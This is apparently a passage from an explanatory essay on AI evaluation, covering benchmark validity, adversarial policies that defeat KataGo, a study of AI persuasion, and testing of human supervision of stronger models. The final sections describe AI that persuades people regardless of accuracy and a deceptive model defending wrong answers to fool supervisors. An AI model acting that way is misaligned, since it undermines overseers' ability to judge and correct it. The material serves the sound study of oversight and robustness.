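
The results support a claim about the generator only for the settings the researchers tested. If no sentence had more than ten words, we can't infer how the model would do on twenty-word sentences. A claim about a named ability needs a different kind of evidence, because more questions from the same generator would have the same flaws.

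We can often safely infer a person's broader abilities from a test result. Someone who passes the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, because studying for it usually builds the understanding that the job requires. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) argues that this inference fails for AI, where a test measures only performance on the test itself. That is too strong as a general rule, since researchers can test whether a model's success carries over to other tasks, but they do need to test this before drawing the inference. The article also quotes the creators of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, as saying that a high score alone would not suggest an ability to do independent research.

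### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits they can't observe directly, such as personality. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises a version for AI by Wallach and colleagues, who separate a broad concept, a precise definition of it, the test and the scores. In the example, the broad concept might be language learning and the precise definition working out word order and endings from 20 translated sentences. The generator and scoring rule are the test, and 85 percent is the score. Even a perfect test of this definition would leave out pronunciation, conversation and remembering words for a year.

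In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent offered evidence of construct validity, 32 percent compared models with people, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

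Shortcuts also undermine construct validity. The Winograd Schema Challenge was supposed to test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. If a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, "it" is the roof. But people write about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, so a model might choose correctly using word associations alone. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes how Elazar and colleagues altered the sentences until they made no sense. The model RoBERTa still got at least 60 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

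Another check is whether tests meant to measure the same ability agree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability. Some benchmarks agreed more because of a shared format than a shared subject. One test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like other tests of bias.

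A model with a high score on one test is not necessarily good at everything. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a common factor behind many scores can largely reflect the models' size. Correlations between test scores also compare models only with each other, not with people. A model might rank first on two tests, scoring 85 percent on one and 60 percent on the other, while people average 72 percent on both. It would then beat the human average on only the first test.

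In an invented domain, a benchmark designer could separate ability from format by testing two abilities, such as working out a grammar and planning moves in a new game, each with both multiple-choice and written answers. If the model outperforms people on both multiple-choice tests but does worse than them on both written ones, its advantage comes from the format. If it outperforms people on both grammar tests but neither game test, the claim that it is better than people at working out a grammar is much more plausible.

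### Why the model won

A model might outperform people because it works faster, remembers more or doesn't get tired. It might follow a simple rule that people know but fail to apply, as when people divide their guesses between A and B instead of always choosing the more common letter. It might also draw on the pooled knowledge of many writers, or draw better conclusions from the same information.

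All of these count as superhuman performance under the stated conditions, but the cause affects how we should expect the model to perform elsewhere. If the model loses its lead when people get a pen and paper, it will probably lead on other tasks that strain human memory, but not in an office where everyone takes notes.

To find the cause, researchers could again change one condition at a time, this time for different randomly assigned groups of people.

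| Possible cause | Change for one group |
|---|---|
| Speed | Remove the time limit |
| Memory | Provide paper and keep all the examples on screen |
| Lack of fatigue | Spread the questions over several short sessions |
| A simple rule that people miss or fail to apply | Teach the rule, then test people on new questions |
| Pooled knowledge | Provide a handbook on how the world's languages work |
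| Better inference | Make all these changes at once and see whether the model still leads |

Suppose the ordinary group again averages 72 percent. People with paper average 79, people who learned the rule average 80, and the other single changes make almost no difference. The group with every change averages 84, one point below the model. Memory and the rule would then explain most of the model's lead. Their separate gains of 7 and 8 points add up to more than the 12-point gain from all the changes together, so they must partly help with the same questions. Testing another group with only paper and the rule would measure this overlap.

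Teaching the rule doesn't show whether people had failed to discover it or failed to use it, so researchers can also ask the ordinary group, before they answer, to write down any rules they noticed. The groups also need to be large. With forty people in each and the same spread of scores as before, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the study would reliably detect only gains of at least 7 or 8 points.

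If the model kept a large lead over the group given every advantage, better inference would be the most likely explanation, but there could be another cause nobody had thought of. A more direct test would increase the number of reasoning steps while keeping the amount of text the same. If the model is better at inference, its lead should grow with the number of steps.

### Winning on average and losing on chosen inputs

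A model can be far better than people on average and still fail badly on inputs chosen to defeat it. The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a publicly available Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is much stronger than any person in normal games.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with an early, weak one and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's neural network for its response to a position, but had no access to the network's weights.

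The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not look ahead. A simple restriction on passing stopped this attack completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against the repaired program. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until just before the capture.

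Visits measure how much KataGo looks ahead, and are roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best people, it lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games to the adversary. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Yet the adversary played Go poorly and lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

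KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries. The defended programs used 65,536 visits per move. The adversaries won 56 percent of games against a KataGo version from May 2024, 42 percent against a program that had been through nine rounds of attack and defence, and 78 percent against a program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer.

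The defences made attacks harder. The program with nine rounds of training usually beat the adversaries it had trained against, and one new adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. But the programs did not learn to handle all versions of a trap that people find easy to avoid. These results may not hold for newer networks, such as the transformer models that KataGo first included in an official version in July 2026.

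The comparison with people is also slightly unfair, because nobody can play thousands of training games against a person who never learns from losing. Someone who could might find similar weaknesses in human players. Even so, the Go results show that a program can be far above human level on average without being reliable everywhere.

A random test can miss such a weakness. If a model always fails on one kind of question that makes up 1 in 10,000 of a generator's output, a test of 400 questions has only a 4 percent chance of including one. An opponent who knows about the weakness can ask that kind of question every time. Designers who want to claim reliability therefore need to search for failures, for example by paying people to find settings of the generator that defeat the model.

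### Whether invented tasks are too artificial

Whether a superhuman result on a narrow test matters depends on the claim being tested. A single clean counterexample is enough to refute the claim that models trained to imitate people can never outperform them, even if the task is useless, such as translating from a made-up language. The transcendence experiments have already produced some counterexamples.

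A counterexample refutes only the universal claim that models cannot exceed human performance. Someone could still argue that models will not exceed people in science or politics, where mistakes are more widely shared and results take years to check. Evidence from invented languages would hardly affect that argument. A model's failure on one invented task would not establish a limit on what models can do either, since another model or training method might succeed.

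Invented tasks may also make models look more capable than they are, because the programs that generate them can supply unlimited practice. Abilities without an answer key are harder to train this way, so a model's lead over humans may well be larger on invented tasks than in most work. The critic is right to ask for a different kind of test to support claims about useful abilities.

### A test of persuasion

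Persuasion matters outside the laboratory. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of people in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

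| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, had paid time to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their own conversations. Their effect was only 1 point higher afterwards, which could be due to chance.

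Hackenburg and colleagues also restricted the AI to find out why it was winning. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply. Because the limit changed length and speed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

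Fatigue probably wasn't the reason, because the people in this study did not become less persuasive over successive conversations. *Artificial Influence* (2023) had listed freedom from fatigue as a possible advantage of AI persuaders.

In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. But in a follow-up of the policy experiments, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

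Unlike a test built on an invented puzzle, this study has experienced experts and measures an outcome that people care about. Random assignment and the control conversations also show that the persuaders caused the changes in opinion. But the researchers can't control what the models already knew, since the training data is full of political arguments. Nobody can calculate how far the best possible persuader would move someone, so the test has no known ceiling. The result comes from text conversations between strangers, and the AI might do worse face to face or against a trusted friend.

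Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so the AI's lead in persuasion is not evidence that it has better judgement about policy.

### Testing people who supervise stronger models

If a model is better than people at a task, its supervisors may be unable to tell whether its answers are correct. Research on this problem is often called scalable oversight. The persuasion study gives reason to worry, because participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). A supervisor's confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether supervision is working.

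Researchers can get a better measure from an invented task, because they have the answer key and can hide it from the supervisors. Suppose a model translates 100 sentences and gets 85 right. A supervisor who can't speak the language approves 80 of the correct translations and 12 of the 15 wrong ones. About 87 percent of the approved translations are correct, hardly better than the 85 percent from approving everything.

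The researchers could then give the supervisor a second model that looks for mistakes and points to the example sentence that exposes each one. If the supervisor still approves 80 correct translations but only 3 wrong ones, 96 percent of the approved translations will be correct. The researchers should also instruct a model to defend wrong answers as convincingly as it can, since a method that works with an honest model may fail with a deceptive one.

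The same set-up can test whether supervision is good enough for training. Researchers reward a model according to the supervisor's judgements, then use the hidden key to check whether the model has learned the language or the supervisor's mistakes. They can also adjust the difficulty to see how far a model can surpass its supervisor before the method stops working.

A method that works for invented languages might still fail for a research plan, where no single example sentence can expose a mistake. Before relying on the method, researchers would need to test it on several invented tasks and then on real questions whose answers become known later, such as the result of an experiment that is still running.
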